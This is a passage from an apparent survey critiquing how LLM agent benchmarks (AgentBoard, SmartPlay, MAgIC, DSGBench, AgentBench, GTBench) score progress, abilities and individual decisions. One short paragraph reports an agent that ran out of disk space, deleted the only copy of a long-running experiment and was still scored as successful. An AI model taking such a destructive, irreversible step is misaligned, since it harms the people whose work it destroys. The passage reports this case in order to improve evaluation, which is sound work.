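In a spreadsheet task, for example, f is the share of cells with the correct value. In the planning games, it is the share of the goal's conditions that hold. If the goal is to have block A on block B and block B on the table, and both blocks are on the table, f is 0.5. WebShop and WebArena use matching scores too.

The second form is for tasks in which intermediate states are hard to compare with the goal, such as household chores, science experiments and text adventures. Ma and colleagues divide the goal into K subgoals, g_1 to g_K. For each one, f is 1 if the agent has reached it and 0 otherwise:

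r_t = the highest value of (f(s_i, g_1) + … + f(s_i, g_K)) / K in any state up to step t

Read literally, this counts only subgoals that match the same state. The software presumably also counts subgoals matched earlier. In one of the paper's examples, taking a shower in a text adventure raises progress from 0.43 to 0.57 (three sevenths to four sevenths), and one observation is unlikely to have matched four subgoals.

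Putting a clean egg in the microwave has four subgoals, each worth 0.25:

| Subgoal reached | Progress rate |
|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 0.25 |
| Take the egg | 0.50 |
| Clean the egg at the sink | 0.75 |
| Put the egg in the microwave | 1.00 |

An agent that searches three cupboards first gets the same score as one that goes straight to the fridge, because detours don't affect the score unless the agent runs out of steps.

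Harmful actions don't lower the progress rate either, since it keeps the highest value reached. If an agent cleans the egg and then throws it in the bin, its progress rate stays at 0.75, the same as for an agent that stops with the clean egg in its hand. This is reasonable for finding out how much of a task a model can do, but the score is a poor guide to the state in which the agent leaves the house.

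### Evidence for the progress rate

Progress rates can separate models that almost always fail. These are averages over AgentBoard's nine tasks, from 2024:

| Model | Success rate | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.9% | 70.0% |
| Llama3-70b | 20.2% | 41.9% |
| CodeLlama-13b | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 7.6% | 30.0% |
| Mistral-7b | 3.9% | 24.6% |
| Llama2-13b | 2.1% | 18.9% |

The success rates of Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b differ by less than two percentage points, but their progress rates differ by almost six. More than half of this gap comes from two tasks, ScienceWorld and the tool questions. In repeated runs the gap was smaller (22.6% for Mistral-7b and 19.1% for Llama2-13b), but the reported error ranges did not overlap.

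The two CodeLlama models rank in opposite order on success rate and progress rate. Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to send the "finish" action in tool tasks, so it made progress without completing them. They see the progress rate's lower sensitivity to such errors as an advantage. It is one for a developer who could fix the problem with a better prompt, but a user waiting for an answer would care more about the success rate.

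Progress rates can also show when an agent gets stuck, which a success rate at the end of the episode does not. Most open-weight models stopped making progress after about six steps, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 kept advancing over 30 steps in the household and planning tasks.

To check the progress rate against human judgement, four of the paper's authors rated 60 trajectories for each of eight tasks. They gave each trajectory 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% without seeing its automatic score. The correlation between their average rating and the progress rate was above 0.95 for every task.

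This is good evidence that the software measures what its designers intended, but outside raters might have judged progress differently. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores match. If people rated three trajectories at 30%, 60% and 90% and the software rated them at 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation would still be 1.

Progress is also much easier to make in some tasks than in others. All 19 models made between 53.6% and 76.5% progress in the web shop, but between 7.8% and 65.5% in ALFWorld. Llama2-13b made 63.5% progress in the web shop but succeeded only 10.8% of the time. One reason is that the web shop score averages over three pages, and the score for the first, the search results, uses the best product listed even if the agent doesn't choose it. Averaging progress rates therefore has the same problem as averaging success rates.

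### Limits of subgoals

People have to write the subgoals, which takes work and can introduce errors. Ma and colleagues checked samples of their annotations, found errors in 25% of the sampled text adventures and 10% of the sampled household tasks, and corrected these and similar cases. They considered using language models to write the subgoals, but the models of 2024 were not good enough at the tasks, though this is probably less of a problem now.

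The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Opening the fridge counts as much toward the score as cleaning the egg, although an agent that opens everything in the kitchen will open the fridge without any plan.

Another limit is that each task needs a single set of subgoals. Ma and colleagues describe it as a unique sequence, but the formula only counts subgoals, regardless of order. The order matters mainly because one step usually makes the next possible. For example, the agent can't clean the egg before taking it out of the fridge.

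Where a goal had several solutions, Ma and colleagues rewrote the task to allow only one. They did this for less than 5% of all problems but 40% of those in ScienceWorld. For example, the original task of freezing orange juice did not specify a method. The new version lists the kitchen, a metal pot, a freezer, a thermometer and a fridge, and requires the agent to monitor the temperature. They say that their changes did not affect difficulty. This is hard to believe in this case, since the agent no longer has to work out where to go or what to use. The rewriting also removes some tasks in which an agent could show that it had found a better way.

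Partial progress is even harder to score in games with an opponent. A chess player who captures a queen may be about to lose, because the opponent may have given it up to force checkmate. If the score kept its highest value, the loser could finish with a high progress rate. Letting the score fall would require estimating the chance of winning from each position, which depends on how well both players will play from there. Damage in AgentBench's card game works as partial credit because an opponent can rarely reverse it, but few games have a quantity like this.

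### Successors since 2025

AgentBench, by Liu and colleagues, now has a version based on function calling, in which a model acts by naming a function and its inputs in a fixed format instead of writing free text. This may reduce the formatting errors that ended many runs in 2023. The top entry on a public leaderboard for this version is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a fairly small open model trained with a method called AgentRL. It scores 70.4%, ahead of GPT-5.

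Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed AgentRL to train one model on several agent tasks by reinforcement learning, and found that the model matched the best models trained on single tasks. The leaderboard entry was trained in AgentBench's own environments, as AgentGym's agents were in theirs. Its lead over GPT-5 is therefore stronger evidence of the value of this training than of general ability.

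The 70.4% is an average across environments, so it isn't comparable with GPT-4's overall score of 4.01 from 2023. Newer entries may not be comparable with each other either, because the harness for the benchmark by Liu and colleagues has changed several times.

Some of the old tasks can no longer distinguish between strong models. In AgentGym, GPT-4-Turbo answered 19 of 20 questions correctly in each of the film and to-do list environments in 2024. ALFWorld is close to this point, since a trained model with 7 billion parameters reached 88%. Few results are available for the leading models of 2026 in any of the three suites, but these models would probably score close to the maximum on many of the simpler tasks.

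Newer benchmarks mostly use more realistic environments. Zhu and colleagues list several in their 2025 survey. In OSWorld, agents control a virtual computer with mouse and keyboard to complete 369 office, system and everyday tasks. Online-Mind2Web extends Mind2Web, the source of AgentBench's browsing tasks, to websites whose content changes. WebCanvas, which also uses more realistic websites, still gives some partial credit by checking intermediate points on the way to a goal.

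*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil et al., 2025) tests tool use through single function calls and longer tasks in which earlier calls change the situation. It also tests whether a model avoids calling a function when it shouldn't. The best models of 2025 were very good at single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks, so a benchmark made up only of single calls would have missed the main differences between them.

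## Separate scores for separate abilities

A success rate or win rate shows how well an agent did, but not which abilities helped it or held it back. An agent that fails to put a clean egg in the microwave may have planned badly, forgotten where the egg was, or sent commands in a format that the environment rejects. A developer would fix each of these problems differently. SmartPlay, AgentBoard, MAgIC and DSGBench therefore provide a capability breakdown, a set of scores each meant to measure one ability.

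There are two main ways to score an ability separately. The first is to reweight whole-game scores, so that a game that seems to need a lot of planning counts heavily towards the planning score. The second is to count events within games, such as correct votes or valid commands. SmartPlay reweights, MAgIC counts events, AgentBoard does both, and DSGBench counts events and then takes weighted averages across games. Reweighting needs no new data, but it depends on the designers' opinion of what each game requires. Counting needs an event that reflects the ability, which can be hard to find.

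### SmartPlay's nine scores from six games

Wu and colleagues grade each SmartPlay game on nine capabilities, from 1 up to 3 or 4. They also rescale the game scores so that 0 is the lowest possible result and 1 is the average of three human players, who included some of the authors. A model's score for a capability is then:

capability score = sum of (grade × game score) / sum of grades

This is the calculation for planning and spatial reasoning, using the 2023 results of GPT-4-0613, one of two GPT-4 versions in the study:

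| Game | Score | Planning grade | Grade × score | Spatial grade | Grade × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.83 | 3 | 2.49 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Messenger, level 2 | 0.93 | 2 | 1.86 | 2 | 1.86 |
| Crafter | 0.26 | 3 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Minecraft | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 3 | 1.83 |
| Total | | 11 | 7.65 | 10 | 6.95 |

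Planning comes to 7.65/11 = 0.70 and spatial reasoning to 6.95/10 = 0.70. GPT-4 did well at the Tower of Hanoi (0.83) and badly at Crafter (0.26), the two games that demand the most planning, so the planning score doesn't describe its performance in either. Crafter also has the top grade for seven of the nine capabilities, so a poor result there lowers almost every score, and the formula can't show which ability was missing.

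Averaging also hides most of the differences between abilities. GPT-4-0613's game scores range from 0.26 to 1.00, but its nine capability scores all fall between 0.65 (handling mistakes) and 0.78 (understanding odds).

Planning and reasoning have the same grades in all six games, so every model gets the same score for both. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4-0613 did slightly worse than GPT-4-0314 on planning and reasoning, but this is one finding that appears twice, because the scores are 0.70 and 0.74 for both abilities. Even without this overlap, all nine scores are averages of the same six numbers, so at most six can vary independently.

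A difference in planning scores may also have little to do with planning. Wu and colleagues say that Claude was better than Google's Bard, especially in planning, reasoning and following instructions. The formula gives Claude 0.46 for planning and Bard 0.42. But both scored 0.67 at the Tower of Hanoi and almost nothing at Crafter (0.05 and 0.04). Claude's lead comes from Messenger and from rock-paper-scissors, which has the lowest planning grade.

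The scores also include games that don't test the ability in question. For four of the capabilities, including spatial reasoning, a grade of 1 means that the game doesn't need the ability at all, but the game still counts towards the score. A model could therefore improve its spatial reasoning score by getting better at rock-paper-scissors. The slot machines, rock-paper-scissors and the Tower of Hanoi supply 3 of the 10 units of weight in that score. Without them, GPT-4-0613's score falls from 0.70 to 4.21/7 = 0.60. Its score for handling mistakes falls from 0.65 to 0.52 when the games that don't need that ability are left out.

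The formula for the capability scores removes nearly all of the difference between abilities that a breakdown is supposed to show. Planning and understanding odds have almost opposite grades. The Tower of Hanoi gets 3 for planning and 1 for odds, while the slot machines get 1 and 3. Across the eight models, the results in these two games have a correlation of 0.68, so some models were clearly better at one than at the other. But the capability scores for planning and odds have a correlation of 0.99.

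### AgentBoard's grades and its count of valid actions

AgentBoard has a better ratio of tasks to abilities, with nine tasks and six skills. Ma and colleagues grade the tasks as follows:

| Task | Memory | Planning | World modelling | Self-reflection | Grounding | Spatial navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ScienceWorld | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
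| Text adventures | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning games | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| WebShop | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| WebArena | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool questions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tool operations | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the criteria are measurable. The memory grade depends on whether an agent can finish within about 2,000 or 4,000 tokens, and the planning grade depends on the average number of subgoals. World modelling means knowing or finding out how the environment works. Self-reflection means using feedback, and its grade is highest where the environment gives no error messages. Grounding means turning a plan into an action that the environment accepts.

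No two skills have the same grades. A task that needs no spatial navigation gets 0 for that skill, which avoids SmartPlay's problem with irrelevant games. The grades are still debatable. For example, WebArena counts as a test of two-dimensional navigation, although the agent moves around websites.

Applying SmartPlay's formula to these grades and to GPT-4's progress rates from 2024 gives scores from 61% for spatial navigation to 72% for grounding. (AgentBoard's own charts may use a different formula.) Spatial navigation stands out most, probably because its score is the only one that excludes some tasks. Without WebArena, GPT-4 would score 67% on it.

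For grounding, Ma and colleagues also count events. Their grounding accuracy is the share of an agent's actions that are valid, so AgentBoard offers a rare chance to compare the two methods on the same skill:

| Model | Grounding from reweighted progress rates | Share of valid actions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70b | 45% | 65.7% |
| Vicuna-13b-16k | 25% | 68.7% |

The methods rank the two models in opposite order. Vicuna usually sent valid commands but made little progress with them. Reweighting lowers the grounding score for every failed task, whatever the cause, so Vicuna scores low on something it did fairly well. The count of valid commands is closer to what Ma and colleagues mean by grounding. It is also more useful to a developer because it shows that Vicuna's output format needs less work than its choice of actions.

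An agent can have a higher share of valid actions and still make less progress. In ScienceWorld, only 22.8% of GPT-4's actions were valid, but it made 78.8% progress, while Lemur-70b made 33.4% progress with 47.8% valid actions. Perhaps GPT-4 tried different wordings until one worked, which uses more steps but can still solve the task.

An average over tasks can mislead here too. Text-Davinci-003 had a low average grounding accuracy of 58.9%, mainly because fewer than 30% of its actions were valid in BabyAI, ScienceWorld, WebArena and ALFWorld. Ma and colleagues suggest that it struggles with using tools but is good at planning, although in their own results 95.2% of its actions were valid in the tool questions and 82.5% in the tool operations.

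### What MAgIC counts

*MAgIC* defines seven ability scores. One is rationality, the share of selfish choices discussed earlier. The other six are:

| Ability | Formula | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Correct votes / all votes | Chameleon and Undercover, as an ordinary player |
| Reasoning | Correct deductions / all deductions | Chameleon and Undercover |
| Deception | Wins / games, plus 0.25 × wrong guesses of the secret word / all guesses | Chameleon and Undercover, as the odd one out |
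| Self-awareness | 0.6 × share of roles identified correctly in Chameleon, plus the same share in Undercover | Chameleon and Undercover |
| Cooperation | Games that end in agreement / all games | Cost sharing |
| Coordination | Agreements that the tested model proposed / all agreements | Cost sharing |

The reasoning score is the share of correct answers when the model identifies the other players' roles and predicts what those players have deduced. If it gets 6 of 10 roles and 2 of 10 deductions right, it scores 8/20 = 40%. The self-awareness formula gives Chameleon less weight because players can identify their own role more easily in that game. If the formulas are read literally, deception scores could reach 125% and self-awareness scores 160%.

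These are the results, from models of 2023 and 2024 and in per cent:

| Model | Judgement | Reasoning | Deception | Self-awareness | Cooperation | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.0 | 34.8 | 65.0 | 73.0 | 85.7 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 81.2 | 37.0 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 66.7 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4 | 83.8 | 32.3 | 75.0 | 55.0 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.5 | 24.5 | 77.5 | 25.9 | 57.1 | 9.5 |
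| Claude 2 | 45.0 | 34.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 71.4 | 23.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 43.8 | 25.8 | 32.5 | 41.1 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Cohere | 42.5 | 27.8 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 71.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 45.0 | 37.0 | 40.0 | 53.2 | 42.9 | 4.8 |

Judgement is the most convincing of the six scores, because the purpose of a vote is to find the odd one out. With three players, a random vote for one of the other two is right half the time, so scores need to be compared with 50%. Five of the eight models scored between 42.5% and 52.5%, which shows little or no judgement. The other three scored far above chance.

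The deception score is the least convincing. Every value Xu and colleagues report is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if the score were just the share of wins in 40 games, so the term for wrong guesses seems to have had little or no effect. A player can win these games without deceiving anyone, for instance because the opponents vote badly. GPT-3.5-turbo has the highest deception score, but in the paper's example it gives straightforward clues, such as mentioning a salon or barbershop when its word was "hair cut". Xu and colleagues remark that the models in this example didn't tend to deceive without the special prompting method. Measuring deception itself would require checking whether a clue was misleading and whether it changed what the other players believed.

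The cooperation score is the win rate in the cost-sharing game, which a model can raise by offering to pay more. For instance, GPT-3.5-turbo reached agreement more often than GPT-4 (57.1% against 47.6%), but at a higher average cost (37.3 against 30.5).

Coordination has a different problem, because the printed scores don't follow the printed formula. The formula divides by the number of agreements, but the scores are all multiples of 1/21, and 21 is the total number of games. GPT-4 reached 10 agreements and proposed all 10, so its printed score is 10/21 = 47.6%, but the formula gives 10/10 = 100%. o1 proposed 14 of its 18 agreements, so its printed score is 14/21 = 66.7%, but the formula gives 14/18 = 78%. The formula would therefore rank GPT-4 ahead of o1. Both are reasonable measures, but the printed scores show how often a model brings about an agreement, while the formula shows what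 share of its agreements the model proposed.

### Radar charts and their area

Xu and colleagues plot each model's seven scores on a radar chart, which has one axis per ability, and join them to form a polygon. They report that models with larger polygons win more often, and conclude that this validates the metrics.

The area and the overall win rate are related by construction, so the area should rise with the win rate. The overall win rate averages seven roles. Cooperation is the win rate in one of them, deception comes from wins in two, rationality counts choices that make winning more likely in another two, and judgement counts the votes that help to decide the remaining two. The area also doesn't show which abilities matter. Across the eight models, judgement has a correlation of 0.97 with the win rate, but reasoning has only 0.36. Llama-2-70B, which won least often, ties for first place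 in reasoning.

Area is also a poor way to combine scores, because it depends on the order of the axes. For seven scores a₁ to a₇ it is:

area = ½ × sin(360°/7) × (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + … + a₇a₁)

Only neighbouring scores are multiplied together, so two high scores add more area side by side than apart. On a chart with four axes, scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give an area of 0.5, while 1, 0, 1 and 0 give an area of 0. The same effect can change MAgIC's ranking:

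| Order of the axes | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, reasoning, deception, self-awareness, cooperation, coordination, rationality | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Reasoning, rationality, self-awareness, deception, judgement, coordination, cooperation | 0.92 | 0.95 |

GPT-4-turbo is ahead in the first row, which uses the order in the results table, but GPT-4 is ahead in the second with the same scores. Even with the first order, a larger area doesn't always mean a higher win rate. Claude 2's area is about 8% larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but it won less often (34.0% against 39.3%).

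Finally, area grows with the square of the scores, so it exaggerates differences. Xu and colleagues report a more than threefold gap between o1 and Llama-2-70B, but the averages of the two models' seven scores differ by a factor of 2.1 and their win rates by 2.3. They also report that the prompting method improved the models' abilities by 37% on average, a figure also calculated from areas. Raising every score by 17% would produce it, since 1.17² ≈ 1.37. A plain average of the scores would avoid both problems.

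### DSGBench's five dimensions

Tang and colleagues take their abilities from theories of human thinking. Strategic planning and real-time decision-making correspond to the slow, deliberate thought and fast intuition described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Social reasoning and team collaboration come from Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, in which thinking depends on other people and tools as well as on the individual. Adaptive learning comes from Ward Edwards's work on decisions in changing conditions. Each dimension combines measures from two or more games:

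| Dimension | Games | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning | StarCraft II, Civilization, Diplomacy, Stratego | 13 | Resources collected, new cities, key pieces still alive |
| Real-time decision-making | StarCraft II, Street Fighter III | 5 | Actions per minute |
| Social reasoning | Diplomacy, Werewolf | 2 | One measure from each game |
| Team collaboration | Diplomacy, Werewolf | 4 | Two measures from each game |
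| Adaptive learning | StarCraft II, Civilization, Street Fighter III, Stratego | 8 | Win rate and share of valid actions in each game |

The theories give a reason to study these abilities, but they don't show that the measures capture them. The clearest mismatch is adaptive learning, which Tang and colleagues define as continuous improvement through experience and feedback but measure by win rate and valid actions. Neither shows improvement. A model that played equally well in all ten matches would outscore one that began badly and ended well if its average was higher. Researchers could measure learning by letting the agent keep a record of earlier matches and comparing its later results with its first ones.

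In StarCraft II, the planning score includes resource collection, which measures the minerals and gas that an agent gathers. The main text defines it as a total, but the appendix divides that total by the length of the game. The two definitions can rank agents differently. An agent that gathers 1,000 units a minute for 10 minutes collects 10,000, while one that gathers 800 a minute for 20 minutes collects 16,000. The second agent has a higher total despite its lower rate because its game lasted longer.

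Supply utilisation is the share of the agent's supply capacity that its workers and soldiers use. It can be fairly high even when the agent is playing badly. In an example from the paper, an agent ten minutes into the game uses 23 of 31 units of supply, or 74%, but has only three soldiers and 5,390 unspent minerals. A higher value isn't always better, because at 100% the agent can't train anything until it builds more capacity, which good players try to avoid. A third measure, the share of collected resources that the agent spends, would reveal the unspent minerals, so the measures are more informative together than alone.

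Because the measures have different units, Tang and colleagues rescale each one before combining them:

rescaled result = (average result − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

If a measure can range from 0 to 50 and a model averages 20 over ten matches, its rescaled result is 0.4. The upper limit is obvious for a percentage but not for actions per minute or resources. If the designers set that limit at 100 instead of 50, the same play would score 0.2.

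The full formula is then:

S = sum over dimensions of W × β × (sum over measures of w × rescaled result)

Here w is the weight of a measure, W is the weight of a dimension, and β is an adjustment factor between 0 and 1. Dimension weights of 0.25 for strategic planning, 0.15 for team collaboration and 0.20 for each of the others reproduce all six overall scores in the paper. The β factors must therefore either equal 1 or already be included in the dimension scores. In the second case, a β below 1 would cap the dimension score, so even perfect play would score only 50 with a β of 0.5.

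### DSGBench's results from 2025

The results are the same in both versions of the paper, beginning with the one that Tang and colleagues published in March 2025. Each number is an average over ten matches per scenario:

| Model | Planning | Real-time | Social | Team | Adaptive | Overall (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.88 | 48.45 | 60.17 | 22.46 | 64.23 | 56.16 ± 1.70 |
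| GPT-4o | 54.59 | 40.47 | 83.27 | 34.31 | 52.79 | 54.10 ± 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 51.92 | 46.97 | 68.23 | 26.85 | 68.50 | 53.75 ± 1.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.94 | 52.32 | 74.25 | 26.18 | 47.68 | 47.01 ± 3.02 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.47 | 66.35 | 40.78 | 26.33 | 34.35 | 45.11 ± 1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 36.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 17.72 | 10.94 ± 0.24 |

The dimensions separate the models much better than SmartPlay's capabilities do. A different model leads in each of strategic planning, real-time decisions and social reasoning, and some of the gaps are far larger than the variation between runs. For instance, Llama-3.1-70B is 26 points ahead of GPT-4o in real-time decisions and 42 points behind it in social reasoning. These models evidently differ in more than general strength, even if the names of the dimensions don't describe the differences exactly.

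The overall scores don't fully support the paper's conclusions. Tang and colleagues describe a substantial gap between closed and open models, and call DeepSeek-V2.5's score of 53.75 "significantly lower" than those of Gemini and GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-V2.5 is 0.35 points below GPT-4o, less than either model's standard deviation, and almost seven points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. The order of the top models also depends on the weights. If social reasoning had a weight of 0.25 and planning 0.20, GPT-4o and Gemini would both score about 55.5.

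The dimension scores don't fully support some of the paper's explanations. The paper cites Gemini's planning score of 72.88 as evidence of its strength in games such as Civilization, but that score combines four games and might come mostly from the other three. Results for each game would show whether it does.

Comparing scores across a row is also risky. GPT-4o's scores of 83 for social reasoning and 34 for team collaboration don't show that it is worse at teamwork, because no model scores above 35 for team collaboration and that scale may be harder. SmartPlay's comparison with human players is more useful here, because a score of 0.5 at least means halfway between the lowest possible result and what those players achieved.

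Llama-3.1-8B scored 0 for planning, social reasoning and team collaboration because, according to the paper, it couldn't follow the instructions and produce valid actions in some scenarios. One weakness can therefore lower several ability scores. The model may well be bad at all three, but these scores can't show whether it is. A benchmark could report the share of valid actions next to each ability score, so that readers can see when a low score mainly reflects invalid actions.

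### How to test a breakdown

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with tests of human abilities, and their usual checks would work here too. The first is whether scores on different tasks for the same ability correlate. If the Tower of Hanoi and Crafter both measure planning, models that do well at one should tend to do well at the other, beyond what their general strength would predict. This check requires several tasks per ability, preferably in different formats. DSGBench has four games for planning but only two for social reasoning, and both involve a lot of conversation. A talkative model could do well in both for reasons unrelated to understanding other players.

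Scores for different abilities should also rank models differently. If two scores rank every model the same way, the benchmark could drop one without losing much. SmartPlay's scores for planning and reasoning rank every model the same way by design, and its scores for planning and understanding odds nearly do.

The most useful check of a planning score is whether it predicts results in a new game that needs planning better than the model's overall average does. SmartPlay's published results allow a very small version of this test, with the Tower of Hanoi treated as the new game. Ranking the eight models by their planning scores from the other five games puts 25 of 27 pairs in the right order. (Claude and Bard tied, so that pair doesn't count.) Ranking them by a plain average of the same five games gets 24 pairs right. The planning grades therefore improve the prediction by one pair, Claude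 and Text-Davinci-003, whose planning scores differ by less than 0.003. Eight models are too few to prove that the grades are useless, but they provide almost no evidence that the grades help.

Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which AgentBoard results correlated with scores on reasoning and coding tests, while AgentBench results correlated with scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. This suggests that the two benchmarks measure somewhat different things, as Ma and colleagues intended when they chose tasks for AgentBoard that need more planning. The analysis doesn't show whether AgentBoard's separate scores for planning and memory are accurate. Xu and colleagues say they have not explored whether MAgIC's metrics help in real-life scenarios, and Tang and colleagues leave open how far DSGBench's findings apply to new games.

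Researchers can also change one demand of a task and keep the rest the same. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the plan longer without changing the rules, so performance should drop more for a model with a low planning score than for one with a high score. DSGBench already allows a similar change in StarCraft II, where the game can either pause while the agent decides or keep running. If the real-time score measures how well a model acts in real time, it should predict which models do worse when the game keeps running.

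## Judging single decisions

Success rates, progress rates and ability scores don't show which decision lost the game. Researchers who look for that decision call their work trajectory analysis, but they use the term for four different things: storing the trajectory, labelling how the episode failed, labelling errors step by step, and scoring each decision against a reference such as the best available move.

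### One lost game at four levels

Suppose ten sticks lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A player who leaves a multiple of four can always win, because whatever the opponent takes next, the player can bring the total down to the next multiple of four. An agent moves first and loses:

| Turn | Player | Takes | Sticks left | Best move |
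|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | 2 | 8 | Take 2 |
| 2 | Opponent | 1 | 7 | None (every move loses) |
| 3 | Agent | 1 | 6 | Take 3 |
| 4 | Opponent | 2 | 4 | Take 2 |
| 5 | Agent | 3 | 1 | None (every move loses) |
| 6 | Opponent | 1 | 0 | Take 1 |

A stored log contains everything in the table except the last column. A failure label adds that the agent played to the end and lost. A step label marks turn 3 as an error and may include the type of error, such as a miscalculation. A reference grades every turn. In this game, the agent's first move was perfect, its second turned a winning position into a losing one, and its third made no difference because the game was already lost.

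The agent lost despite a good move at turn 1, but it could also have won despite its bad move at turn 3. If the opponent had taken one stick at turn 4, the agent could have left four and won. The game would then have counted as a success in the win rate, and a training method that imitates successful episodes, like AgentEvol, would have taught the agent to repeat the mistake.

Practical tasks have the same problem, and the stakes are higher. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

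### How AgentBench runs ended

Liu and colleagues label each run in AgentBench with one of five reasons for ending. These are the shares, in per cent, for the models of 2023:

| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit or repetition | History too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
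| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Web shop | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

Developers can use the labels to decide where to start. More than half of the database runs ended because the model broke the required format, which the environment checks strictly, with no second try. In the household runs, the main problem was that the model tried actions the environment doesn't offer.

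The labels for how a run ended are much less useful for judging decisions. A run can end normally and still fail. In the operating system task, 75% of runs ended normally but the average success rate was 10.8%, so about six in seven of the runs that ended normally must have failed. In the household task, 13.1% ended normally and 13.0% succeeded, so a normal ending there apparently meant success. The turn-limit label covers both an agent that repeated one useless command and an agent that was one step from the goal, though Liu and colleagues take the many runs with this label as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making. Neither label identifies the step where a run went wrong.

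### GPT-4's mistakes in GTBench

Duan and colleagues did look at individual turns. They read GPT-4's matches against conventional programs, in which the model reasoned step by step before each move, and sorted its mistakes into five types:

| Type of error | Meaning | Share | Count out of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The plan is reasonable but the move doesn't fit it | 45.10% | 23 |
| Missed endgame | The model overlooks an immediate win or loss | 33.33% | 17 |
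| Overconfidence | The model ignores a risk while pursuing a bigger reward | 15.69% | 8 |
| Misinterpretation | The model misreads the position, such as who owns a piece | 9.80% | 5 |
| Calculation error | The model gets the arithmetic wrong | 9.80% | 5 |

"Factual error" is a confusing name for the largest group. In the paper's example from Breakthrough, GPT-4 sensibly plans to fend off a frontal attack but then moves pieces at the back that can't stop it. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model can plan but has trouble choosing moves that carry out its plans.

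The percentages add up to 113.7%, so some turns must have more than one label. They also don't fit the stated sample of 157 turns. For example, 33.33% of 157 is 52.3 turns, whereas all five percentages correspond to whole numbers of turns if the total is 51 or a multiple of 51. The paper also describes the sample as 50 matches with five turns each, which would be 250 turns.

This changes how reliable GPT-4 appears. If 51 is the number of turns that contained a mistake, GPT-4 made a factual error in 23 of 157 turns, or about 15%. If the base is 153 turns, it made one in 69 of them, or 45%. The order of the error types is the same either way.

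### DSGBench's tracker

Tang and colleagues built a tracker for DSGBench that records each decision with its context and outcome. It identifies the agent's actions from the game's programming interface, with the help of hand-written rules, and labels each by type, such as resource allocation or unit production. The context includes units, reserves, earlier events and the opponent's recent actions, and the outcome is the decision's effect on the game. The tracker also infers the agent's intermediate goals from the model's written reasoning.

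In the StarCraft II cases, the agent builds up its economy without defences, keeps researching upgrades while an enemy force grows, and misses a late-game chance to expand. In Stratego, where players can't see the rank of enemy pieces, it sends a scout forward too early, advances its strongest piece without reacting to newly revealed defenders, and overlooks possible bombs. Tang and colleagues conclude that LLM agents have trouble reasoning from incomplete information and balancing long-term plans with immediate needs.

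Several verdicts don't match the moves they are about. The agent that supposedly failed to expand listed "expand to new resource location" as the last of its five actions. The early-game analysis is critical of the focus on the economy, yet the suggestions printed with it include more workers and another expansion. In Stratego, the move that supposedly ignored the bombs was made with a miner, which can defuse them, and the model had written that the move would put the miner in a position to do so. At that point the agent had 20 pieces left and its opponent had 9.

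Even without these contradictions, the cases would be anecdotes, because each is a single example with no evidence of how often the pattern occurs or whether winning agents do the same. To establish a finding, researchers would have to define the pattern in advance, for example as building no defensive unit within two minutes of sighting an enemy army. A program could then count such cases in every game and compare wins with losses. The tracker already stores most of the information needed for this analysis.

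### GAMEBoT's sub-problems

A program can check parts of a decision if the model has to write them down separately. Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *GAMEBoT*, split each decision in eight games into two or three questions with definite answers. Before it moves, the model must answer them in a fixed format, and a program compares the answers with the correct ones. The last column gives GPT-4o's scores, some of which are accuracy and some F1, from 0 to 1:

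| Game | Questions before each move | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Can you win at once? Can your opponent? | 0.66, 0.55 |
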